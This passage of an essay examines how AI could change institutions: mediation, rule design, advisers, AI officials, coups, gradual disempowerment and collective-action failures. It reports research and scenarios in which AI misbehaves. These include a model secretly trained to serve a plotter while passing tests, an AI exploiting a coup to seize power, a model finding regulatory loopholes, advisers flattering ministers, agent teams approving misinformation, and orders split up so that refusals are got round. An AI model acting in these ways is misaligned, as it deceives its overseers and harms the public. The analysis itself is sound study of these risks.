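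Experiments have tested smaller parts of the job. *Robots in the Middle* (2024) compared messages that AI models and people wrote to help the two sides of a dispute. Evaluators rated the AI's message as good as or better than the human's in 84% of scenarios. They liked its clear, smooth tone, and marked down human writers who proposed very specific solutions or said who was at fault. But neither the human writers nor the evaluators had experience of mediation.

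*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) simulated whole mediations between AI agents and had another AI model judge the results. To check the judge, legal experts scored 50 cases on each of three measures. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI judge's agreement with the experts was 0.67 on the risk that a case would end up in court, but only 0.36 on whether the parties were satisfied. The experts' agreement with one another on satisfaction was also low, at 0.34. This is a serious gap because a wage deal or a treaty is unlikely to last if the parties resent it, and a simulation that cannot measure resentment could recommend many bad deals.

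When more is at stake than a deposit or a late delivery, negotiators would also want to know whether the mediator favored one side. Two governments, for example, would have to agree on whose AI to use, and it may be hard to build one that can be shown not to secretly favor its developer.

### Designing rules

An AI can also search for a rule that leads self-interested people to benefit the group. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this with a four-player game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then determines each player's share. If the rule splits the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in (1.6 divided by 4), and the other three get 1.2 between them. Each player therefore does best by contributing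 nothing, even though the group does best when everyone contributes everything.

Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained virtual players to imitate them, including how they voted. They then used the virtual players to train an AI system to find rules that won more votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a final round with money at stake.

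With 2,508 participants, the AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against an equal split and 60.8% against a rule that paid players in proportion to what they put in. Its closest rival paid players according to the share of their own coins they had given, so that two coins out of two counted for as much as ten out of ten. The AI's rule won 54.5% against that rival overall, but only 47.4% in the most unequal games, where one player started with ten coins and the others with two or four each. That result was too close to show which rule players preferred. The AI's rule was quite similar to this rival but treated free riders more harshly, paying almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins.

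Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees to share out the fund, paying them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to the referees' decisions by 63.3% to 36.7%. The referees tended to be too lenient with the richest player and to reward poorer players too little for giving generously.

In a further test, Koster and colleagues replaced the virtual players with perfectly selfish ones, and the AI designed a rule that paid out mainly to the poorer majority. When real people played under this rule, those with the most coins soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. An AI that designs taxes or benefits could fail in the same way if its model of the public is slightly wrong.

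The game's common fund started afresh in each round, unlike a fishery or a forest. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) therefore used a pool that runs dry if players keep too much of what it gives them. Groups of four played 160 games of up to 40 rounds. Under equal shares, the pool usually collapsed, and only 5% of games reached the end. A rule that gave more to players who had put more back kept 60% of games going, but in each of those at least one player had stopped receiving anything. The AI's rule kept 65% going, and in 55% of those all four players were still active. It gave generously when the pool was full, and briefly cut off players who put too little back.

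The researchers then studied what the AI did and wrote a simple rule that worked about as well, and players liked it better. This is probably the best way to use AI for such a job, because the people involved get a rule they can read, argue about and apply without the AI.

Real policies are harder to test. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one AI model played 100 American taxpayers and another set their taxes. The resulting tax rates came close to those economic theory recommends, but the simulated people never learned new skills, and they changed how much they worked as soon as the tax changed. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept agents' preferences and payoffs the same and found that changing only how they interacted, such as who moved first or whether they could communicate, could change the outcome for the group. A policy might therefore do well in a simulated country because of details that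 nobody thought of as part of the policy.

People also look for ways round rules. To see whether AI would do the same, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. For 32 of them, they took real regulations with known loopholes and removed the later fixes. One was the US rule that protects company insiders from insider trading charges if they plan their trades in advance, which for years let them start trading soon after making a plan. The researchers trained a model to score as well as it could under each set of rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. It found loopholes matching 61% of the fixes that regulators had made or proposed.

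The result partly reflects memory, since the model may have read about these cases. Sampling many answers from the untrained model matched 54%. But training also led the model to find loopholes in settings that Liu and colleagues had invented. They suggest using such models to audit rules, which seems sensible for a legislature that wants to know how companies will respond to a new tax. However, auditing would not close every loophole, because each time the researchers added a fix, training pushed the model towards subtler loopholes, and companies can use the same kind of model.

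### Monitoring officials and firms

A supervisor who can read only one contract in a hundred has to trust the people who signed the rest. An AI system could read them all, compare the prices, dates and owners, and give investigators a list of suspicious contracts. This would make monitoring cheaper, which could reduce the public's losses from officials who pursue their own aims.

The list's usefulness depends on how rare the offence is. Suppose a city signs 10,000 contracts a year and 100 of them are corrupt. A tool that catches 90% of the corrupt contracts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would list 585 contracts, 495 of them honest. Investigators would still find corruption far more often than by picking contracts at random. But a mayor could single out a rival who was wrongly flagged, and officials could learn what the tool looks for and avoid it. The tool also wouldn't help a city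 that has no honest investigators to use the list.

As governments hand more decisions to AI, supervisors will also have to monitor the AI. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney likes the idea of letting oversight committees and inspectors audit this reasoning with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An inspector might check whether an AI system considered applicants' political views when deciding on their benefits. The department could prove that the written reasoning passed this check without handing over the case files.

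Such a check could make it easier for secretive departments to accept oversight. But it would be only as good as the inspector's test, and a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. Watney also wants independent auditors to check AI companies, on the constitutional principle that competing ambitions should keep each other in check.

### Reducing AI risk before alignment is solved

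Raymond Douglas combines these uses into a plan in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. He argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, it will be because they were too bad at reasoning, coordinating or steering their institutions. Above some level of competence, a society could avoid nearly all disasters of its own making. More advanced AI brings more danger, but also much better tools for reaching that level. Douglas concludes that improving these abilities might deserve even higher priority than technical work on AI alignment. A society good enough at them could delay building dangerous AI for as long as it needed to.

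The plan relies on a tipping point past which progress would sustain itself, because better reasoning should help people see the value of better reasoning and put more effort into it. A commenter doubted that any level of competence would be enough, because new problems would keep turning up. Douglas agreed that the work would never end, and said he was aiming for a point from which society could keep solving problems as they arose. Nobody knows where that point is. The first steps also may not lead there, since a group can become much better at coordinating and use the ability to cheat everybody else. Another commenter imagined the world dividing into a few well-organised factions, each wrong about something important and all hostile to one another.

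The internet is a worrying precedent. One commenter argued that a person in 1980 would have expected the internet to do more than today's chatbots to help people coordinate and make sensible decisions, and that in practice it made things both better and worse. Another remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative, and blamed the change on companies that measured engagement and discovered that anger increased it. Douglas expects current AI models to have mixed effects too if nobody tries to steer them, but he thinks there are some advantages this time. The head of an AI company is more likely to worry about causing human extinction than the head of a social network is to worry about making the world somewhat worse. Power over AI is also concentrated among a few people, which may make AI easier to steer, and much of the benefit could come from helping a small number of powerful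 people.

That last point is also part of his answer to the objection that institutions adopt new tools slowly. He thinks the AI models of the time (he mentions Anthropic's Claude 4) might already be good enough for the tools that nearly everyone would need. Only a few people would have to adopt the tools that require more capable AI, such as those for international agreements or the oversight of AI laboratories. This reply is good on the technology but weaker on the people, because a head of government can have an excellent forecasting tool and still ask her old friends what to do.

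Tools that help institutions decide and coordinate can spread without very advanced AI. A commenter suggested that the most successful recent example was Community Notes on the social network X, where users write corrections to misleading posts and a fairly simple algorithm selects notes that people with different views find helpful.

Conflicts of values are harder to resolve, and Douglas accepts that some cannot be reconciled. For example, some people would rather gamble on very fast progress because it might produce a cure in time to save them or their parents. They might still want to gamble even if an AI mediator helped them understand their opponents perfectly. The rest of society could try to buy them off or outvote them, but either would require somebody to use power. Douglas recognises this, and says governments may have to become much stronger in some ways while democratic control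 over them also becomes stronger. He notes that a dictatorship would be the easy way to make a society coherent enough not to destroy itself.

Douglas concedes that the plan fails if AI progress is very fast, but thinks it might work at the pace he then expected if people moved quickly on everything else. Watney, who leads public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance of AI starting to improve itself in a continuous loop within one or two years. Governments had about 25 years to build the main treaties and agencies for nuclear weapons, and he expects them to have much less time for AI. He wants to try several new institutions at once and have detailed proposals ready for when a crisis makes politicians willing to act. That seems the right response to a short deadline, but it also implies that most institutions will face powerful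 AI more or less as they are.

### Advisers that flatter or persuade

More capable AI tools could make institutions' decisions worse if the tools are misaligned. Suppose a minister uses an AI adviser whose developer trains it on user ratings as a proxy for good advice. The adviser may learn that ministers give high ratings to answers that praise their plans. It would then make the minister more confident in her mistakes instead of correcting them. A commenter on Douglas's post thought flattery was probably the biggest obstacle to using AI models as advisers, followed by made-up facts.

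An adviser might also talk people into an aim of its own or its developer's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI has become. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

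The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but the debaters still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

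The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

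Persuasion also affected how much people gave to charity. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also volunteers talking to a stranger in a paid study, so an experienced minister with a staff might be harder to persuade. But even a temporary effect could matter, because a committee can vote on the same day it hears advice, and the vote will stand even if its members later change their minds.

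Institutions could partly protect themselves by limiting the length of an AI's advice, checking its claims before anyone reads it, or asking a second AI to argue the opposite case. A second AI helps less if it comes from the same company as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain a great deal of influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

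How aligned a tool must be before it is safe to use therefore depends on how easily people can check its work. Koster's players could use a sharing rule without trusting the AI that inspired it, because the rule was simple and they could see what it paid them. The conversational AI made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation, and a minister cannot check that many as she reads, so the AI would have to be aligned before she could rely on that sort of advice.

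## Putting aligned AI in place of people inside institutions

A minister with an AI adviser still depends on her officials, who can delay her plans, leak them or do something else instead. She would depend on them much less if AI systems did their jobs. Systems that reliably followed instructions would have no careers or friends to look after, so agency costs would fall and her department would do more of what she wanted.

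### A tax office without bribes

Suppose a tax inspector finds that a builder owes £100,000, and the builder offers him £20,000 to ignore it. The inspector thinks he has a 5% chance of getting caught, which would cost him £300,000 in pay and pension. His expected loss is £15,000, so taking the bribe gains him £5,000 on average, while the builder saves £80,000 and the public loses £100,000. The office could make the bribe unprofitable by raising the chance of catching him above 6.7%, but it would have to hire auditors to check the inspectors, and then somebody to check the auditors. Most inspectors would refuse the bribe without calculating whether it was worth taking, but the office can't tell which ones would accept, so it has to pay for the checks anyway.

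An AI inspector has no use for a £20,000 bribe, so it bills the builder for the full amount, and the office can let most of its auditors go. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason governments will want AI officials, who would not take bribes, build up power bases or defy their superiors on principle if successfully controlled. They think a government with such officials might collect more tax and have less petty corruption.

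The builder could still try to cheat, for instance by forging invoices. A forgery that fooled one copy of the AI would probably fool them all, whereas a bribe buys only one inspector. He could also bribe whoever writes the AI's instructions. Fewer people would be worth bribing than before, but he would gain much more from bribing one of them.

The bigger change is in what the head of the office can do. Suppose she wants to audit everyone who gave money to the opposition. With a human staff, she needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse, stall or tell a newspaper. An AI that simply follows instructions will start the audits immediately.

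The head is an agent too, and the public is, at some distance, her principal. Let S be what the public loses each year because staff pursue their own aims, H what it would lose if staff carried out every improper order the head would like to give, and c the share of that damage which a human staff would actually let through. The public loses S + cH with a human staff, and H with a perfectly obedient AI. Replacing the staff therefore helps the public only if

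S > (1 − c)H.

If bribery costs £50 million a year, the head's improper orders could do £200 million of damage, and human staff would let through 60% of that damage, then replacing the staff saves £50 million but adds the £80 million of harm they would have prevented. If the head is honest, there are no improper orders to block, and the public gains the full £50 million.

Governments can roughly estimate S from the people they catch, but they can hardly estimate (1 − c)H, because it consists of damage that never happened, often because the head expected a refusal and didn't ask. Reformers are therefore likely to overestimate the gain. H would probably rise as well, since a post with that much power would attract people who want to misuse it.

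Georgia tried something similar with people in 2004, when a reforming government dismissed its entire traffic police and hired a smaller, better-paid force. Roadside bribes became rare. Critics later accused the same government of using prosecutors and prisons against its opponents, which honest traffic police could not prevent.

### Whom the AI obeys

The same difficulty arises with an AI that could replace the Federal Reserve. In the comments under *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, Raymond Douglas accepted that aligning such an AI would partly avoid the problem of aligning the institution. But he thought people would have to align the AI, and then align whatever the AI was aligned to. That would be either an institution, which is the same problem again, or some combination of people's preferences and perhaps of what is good, which is a different hard problem.

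An AI central bank that obeyed the president might cut interest rates before every election. One that obeyed Congress would need clearer orders than Congress usually gives, because the law does not specify how much employment to give up for stable prices. One that obeyed the bank's seven governors would still answer to a human institution, though a much smaller one. This would be some progress, since courts and journalists can watch seven people more easily than thousands. But the governors would also hold alone the power they now share with a large staff.

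Aligning AI with everyone's combined wishes avoids having to choose one person or group for it to obey. But Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values do not supply a single, fixed target, because people disagree and change their minds. AI systems can also change the values by which people later judge them. For example, people who spend years dealing with AI officials may come to accept giving them more power. The AI would then look better aligned even though it had not changed.

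Some philosophers would instead align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for the one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because countries hold elections whose results most losers accept, although nobody has settled what perfect fairness would be. A harder problem is keeping the process in charge once AI systems do the work, since governments listen to people partly because they depend on their work, not only because of elections.

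### What people lose when nobody needs their work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to run. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may also pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

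Kulveit and colleagues think states do much of what they do for people, including providing public schooling and the vote, because they need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a dictator can't treat his soldiers, or their families, too badly. In an interview with Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud attributed democracy more to competition between countries than to moral progress. He argued that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies.

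Firms depend on people both as workers and as customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If wages disappear, firms will sell to whoever has the money. The state could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but people who used to fund the state would then live on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it protects people from a misaligned economy by making them rely more on the state staying aligned.

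Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that harmed its followers badly enough used to run out of them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

People could lose control of institutions without anyone planning it. A company that keeps its human managers may lose to a rival with faster and cheaper AI ones, and a country that keeps human officials may worry about falling behind its neighbours. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of the money lobbying against limits on it. In the milder outcome, people are well off but no longer decide much. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food in an economy that no longer produces for them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. People could lose control in this way even if every AI system did what its operator asked,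 although how separately aligned systems interact is a larger question.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out politics, since its feedback loops all make matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, people respond to what they think a technology means for them, and their response changes what happens next. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People may organise against AI, some countries may adopt it more slowly than others, and users may resent it or grow attached to it.

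Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to wear down resistance and AI surveillance to help governments prevent protests. But much of that assumes AI has already taken over a lot of the work. Jedlička expects the biggest upheavals to come partly from people anticipating powerful AI, so they could come while people still have leverage. A general strike could force a government to negotiate while the country still needs its workers, but the same strike might have little effect ten years later if AI has replaced them.

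His criticism makes the smooth decline in *Gradual Disempowerment* seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win. They might fight over the wrong thing, such as which party controls the AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi praises the paper and thinks the problem would remain even in worlds that avoided more sudden disasters, but knows of no good solution and finds all the known options horrible.

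### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of rentier states, which are funded largely by selling resources such as oil instead of by taxing their citizens. They suggest that such states can more easily ignore their citizens, and that a state funded by AI profits could do the same. They do not test the comparison, but political scientists have debated for decades whether oil income has this effect.

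In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Ross and a co-author replied that the harm appears only from about the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on whether the money goes straight to the government. A government that owned its country's AI systems would then be freer to ignore its citizens than one that had to tax AI companies, which could at least threaten to leave.

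Norway is the best-known exception. It was a settled democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Botswana held elections before its diamond mines opened and has kept holding them, and its governing party accepted defeat in 2024 after 58 years in power. These cases suggest that easy money helps rulers who are already unaccountable more than it corrupts governments that voters can remove. Today's rich democracies facing AI would be more like Norway when it found oil than like Saudi Arabia. But Norwegians went on working, paying high taxes and serving in the army, so Norway offers little evidence about a state that needs none of these.

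The Gulf monarchies come closer to that. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work, but have few political rights. Citizens also have little power over their rulers, but they receive generous benefits and often secure government jobs. So a government may look after people whose work it could do without, which makes the mild version of disempowerment more plausible than the version in which people starve. Being needed is not enough to give people influence, because they must also be able to withhold their work. Employers in the Gulf can replace foreign workers, and governments can send them home. Slave economies depended completely on enslaved people without serving their interests.

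The comparison may also make AI look less dangerous than it is. A government with oil income can do without taxes, but it still needs soldiers, police and oil workers. In late 1978, strikes in Iran's oil fields cut off much of the Shah's income and helped bring him down within months. AI systems and robots might run an oil field without striking.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Their plan depended on storming the Russian parliament building, but officers in the elite units they were counting on refused, and the coup collapsed in three days. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry that AI will let future plotters act with fewer accomplices.

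In the simplest case, a head of government gradually replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. Each replacement may look reasonable, because the AI is cheaper or because a rival country is doing the same. Once these systems make up enough of the army and civil service, he can ignore a court ruling or cancel an election, because few people are left who could refuse his orders.

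A plotter inside an AI company could also secretly train a model to serve him but behave normally in tests. If the government then used that model widely, copies loyal to him would be working throughout the state. The model might also help build its successors and pass on the same loyalty, so later inspectors would have to trust tools that the plot had already compromised. Or a few people at a leading company or in a government might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and break into other people's computers.

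These methods can support each other, and with most of them, better alignment in the narrow sense makes a coup easier. Someone planning a coup wants an AI that is directly aligned with him, since an unreliable one might expose the plot.

One objection is that the rest of the state would have AI too. Parliament's systems could look for signs of a plot, and a general could ask his own AI whether an order was legal. That would help if several institutions had AI of similar quality, but not if the plotter had much better AI or had tampered with the model they all used. Another objection is that software cannot physically occupy a television station, so a military coup would probably still need capable robots or willing soldiers. This objection applies less to elected leaders who stay in office by packing courts and disqualifying opponents, because most of that is office work that AI could do.

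People also disagree about whether a human coup would at least keep AI from taking over. If an AI seized a country for someone and then handed over the power, that would be evidence that alignment worked. But the plotter would have to give the AI great power while letting few people check what it was doing. This would give a misaligned AI a very good chance to seize power for itself, so a coup attempt might well raise the risk of an AI takeover.

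The remedies for coups and gradual disempowerment can conflict. Giving capable AI to many parties makes it harder for one of them to seize power, but it also adds to the competition that pushes people out of their jobs.

### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved team

The case for AI staff assumes that an organisation of well-behaved AI systems will behave as well as each system does on its own. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same jobs to a single AI agent and to teams of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they mainly used its Claude models.

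In ten of the twelve tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so for each client, a real company had allegedly broken the law to solve the same problem. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits, which the mortgage lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. The team consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to imagine a discussion among the people in them before writing its proposal.

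Another AI model graded the proposals from 0 to 1, once for business value and once for how well they kept to the ethical principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored about 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused the job more often, which earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals accounted for only about a fifth of the ethics gap. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. They gave teams an average ethics rating of 0.38 and single agents 0.72.

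The other two tasks were to write programs, which the researchers scored by running them. One program had to choose the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false stories tended to attract more. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The teams' programs got more views and spent less money, but they recommended more false stories and missed more cases of sepsis. The ethics gaps were about 0.14 and 0.15.

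Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Managers had split the work into pieces, and an agent preparing financial projections did not consider how the whole proposal would affect people. Agents with a wider view sometimes objected, but the others ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method, but approved the other one without mentioning the conflict. Adding simple reviews did not close the gap, and structure made little difference across 90 differently organised teams.

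The results depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and almost vanished in the hospital task. In the news task it stayed the same size, although teams and single agents both behaved better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed little or no gap because its single agents also scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format. The experiments therefore show that teams can behave less ethically than single agents, but not that they usually do.

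The researchers also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so a team that was better at pleasing the client would tend to lose ethics points even if nothing had gone wrong with its organisation. In the terms used for single systems, the teams may have been more directly aligned with the client while following their developer's rules less closely. Someone running a company might welcome that, but it is worrying for anyone who hopes that rules built into each AI official will restrain the person in charge.

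### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The most obvious safeguard is to build AI officials that refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers and civil servants should. In the tax office, such an AI would refuse both the builder's bribe and an order to audit the opposition's donors. The public would get rid of S and suffer only part of H, which is better than what it would get from either a human staff or a perfectly obedient AI.

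The AI would first need to know what is lawful. The head could falsely tell it that a court had approved the audits, so it would need a way to check with the court directly. Many orders are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal until a judge rules on them months later. An AI that refused every doubtful order could paralyse a government in an emergency, while one that refused only the clearest crimes would still carry out much of what a careful plotter wanted. A leader with a majority in parliament could also change the law first, and gradual disempowerment can happen without any illegal orders.

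Splitting up an order could get round an AI's refusal. One agent might compile a list of donors, another might look for unusual tax returns among the names it receives, and a third might send the letters. As in the consultancy teams, none of them would see anything obviously wrong. Even an AI that sees something wrong doesn't always refuse, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An AI agent that objects may also have nobody else to tell if its colleagues stop emailing it, whereas a human official can go to a journalist or a court.

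When human staff receive a bad order, some comply and others refuse, and their leader learns something from how many refuse. Copies of one model might all comply or all refuse, so a single mistake about the law could stop a whole department's work or allow a plot to go ahead. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, unless the developers had all trained them the same way.

Whoever can retrain the AI can remove its refusals. For those refusals to work as a safeguard, outsiders must be able to inspect the model, see when anyone changes it and read a record of its instructions. These outsiders must not answer to the person the AI is meant to restrain. A legislature could also require two separate offices to agree before anyone gave AI police or soldiers new orders. These measures apply old ideas about dividing power, and they still depend on people who are willing to use them.

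Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI profits to pay for human participation and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the more companies will try to get round it, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind those that don't. Human oversight can also become a formality, because an official who has to approve a thousand AI decisions a day will soon stop reading them.

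Governments need not replace everyone, however. AI makes the most sense in jobs where bribery is common and the person in charge has little to gain from a bad order, such as checking a builder's invoices. It makes the least sense as a replacement for soldiers, prosecutors, election officials and the people who decide which taxpayers to audit, because theirs are the jobs where a refusal might one day matter most. Keeping people in those jobs would cost money and leave some corruption in place, but they could still refuse a bad order.

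## Whether aligned AI systems add up to an aligned society

Officials who can refuse an order protect the public from a leader who misuses AI, but they help less when nobody is misusing it. AI systems can leave all their operators worse off even if every system is directly aligned, meaning it does what its operator wants, and every operator runs a lawful business.

### Ten firms and one planning office

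Suppose ten firms build houses in the same region and need permits from the same planning office. Each has an AI perfectly aligned with its owner. The AIs discover that a firm can win concessions worth £3 million by sending the office a thousand pages of legal argument. Reading each submission slows the office down, which costs every firm £1 million, including the sender.

A firm that sends the pages is 3 − 1 = 2 better off than if it didn't, whatever the others do. If k of the other nine firms send theirs, it ends up at 2 − k if it sends its own and −k if it doesn't. Each AI therefore correctly recommends sending the pages. But if all ten firms do, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending up at −7, whereas each would be at zero if none did.

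More generally, suppose there are n firms, and an action earns the firm that takes it b but costs every firm, including itself, c. Each firm gains by acting if b is greater than c, but if all of them act, they all lose when b is less than n × c. With more firms, more actions meet both conditions.

A more obedient AI would give the same advice. An AI that cared about everyone would refuse, because the action does £10 million of damage to earn £3 million. But if only one of the ten firms used such an AI, that firm would lose £9 million while its rivals lost £6 million each, so its owner would have a good reason to switch AIs.

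Fishing fleets fell into this trap long before computers existed. More capable AI would find such actions faster, so ten firms that used to find one a year might find twenty. AI would also help the firms escape the trap. If they all signed a contract that fined any firm more than £2 million for sending the pages, each firm would do best not to send them. AI systems could draft the contract in an afternoon and watch for breaches. An AI that served its owner well would suggest the contract, since it would save him £7 million.

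Getting everyone to sign is harder. If nine firms sign and hold back, the tenth can stay out, send its pages and finish at +2, while the others finish at −1. The firms could agree that the contract is void unless all ten sign, but this works only if the tenth believes the others would abandon the contract if it refused.

If it doesn't believe them, and firms can join or leave as they like, the agreement settles at four members. With four firms holding back and six acting, each member loses £6 million and each outsider loses £3 million. The ten firms together lose £42 million instead of £70 million. If a member left, the remaining three would lose £7 million each, no better than without a contract, so the deal would collapse. A fifth member would do better to leave, because it would lose £3 million instead of £5 million. Economists who model climate treaties have found much the same pattern,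 in which only a small group has reason to stay in.

AI could make agreements easier to write and enforce, but it would not remove the advantage of staying out of them. An agreement between the firms would not necessarily help anyone else, either. People waiting for a house also lose from the delays, but they have no say in what the firms agree. Ten firms that were very good at making agreements might also agree to raise prices.

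### A flood of acceptable letters

Public offices may already face something like this. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a citizen uses AI to write thousands of comments on a proposed regulation. Agencies often have a legal duty to process the comments they receive, which was manageable when the effort of writing them kept the numbers down. Each AI-written comment may be polite, relevant and harmless, so it would pass any test of a single output, but together they can overwhelm the agency. Everyone who wants the agency's attention does best by sending more comments, which slows the process for all of them.

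People have flooded institutions with requests and comments without much help from AI. After the 2020 US election, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount, activists sent local offices so many requests for records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff off election work to find documents. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one 19-year-old student had sent more than 7 million of them. These cases show that institutions are vulnerable to floods, but not how much worse AI will make the problem. Many of the 2017 comments were copies of one another, which made them easier to spot, whereas AI can make each one different.

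An agency could filter out AI-written comments, but a strict filter would reject comments from some real citizens, and a loose one would let through large numbers of AI-written ones. It could have an AI sort the comments, but that would give the AI a lot of influence over who gets heard. Fees and complicated forms would reduce the number of comments, mostly by discouraging people with little money or time. A developer could train its model to refuse to write one person's thousandth comment, but it would be hard to justify refusing a thousand people who each want help with one.

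Public opinion could suffer in a similar way. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that people who all consult the same few models will make the same mistakes. They cite the Marquis de Condorcet's 18th-century theorem that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. For example, if 101 voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy an AI that is right 80% of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%.

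The effect would be smaller among real voters than in this example. They were never independent, because they read the same newspapers and talk to their neighbours, and they would not all copy the AI. But a shared mistake from an AI could last longer than one from a newspaper, because people consult an AI in private, while a newspaper's rivals can see its mistakes and correct them.

In a longer draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita and a larger group of colleagues sort such risks by how they relate to alignment. Better alignment would not reduce the flooding of public offices. It might reduce some other risks, such as officials relying on AI explanations that do not match how the AI reached its decision. Some risks come partly from the methods developers use to align AI. Training on user satisfaction can produce flattery, and a model's built-in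 rules can carry its developer's values into any government that rents it. For example, a foreign company might end up deciding which policies a health ministry's AI adviser will discuss.

The flood of comments is a much better example than flattery of a risk that would remain after alignment succeeded, because the AI could do exactly what each citizen asked and still cause the flood. Flattery is a weak example because a flattering adviser is not directly aligned.

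Some people expect societies to adapt to AI, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that institutions have years to adjust to AI, whereas they had decades to adjust to earlier technologies. They do not measure how fast institutions can adjust. Some solutions look fairly simple. For example, an agency that can't read a million comments on a proposed rule could instead pay 200 randomly chosen citizens to discuss it. But the law might have to change first, and the agency would keep receiving comments in the meantime.

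### Is alignment ill-defined, unsolvable and insufficient?

Großmann argues more broadly against trying to secure society one AI system at a time. In his view, alignment is not well defined, nobody can solve it in general even with a definition, and solving it would not be enough.

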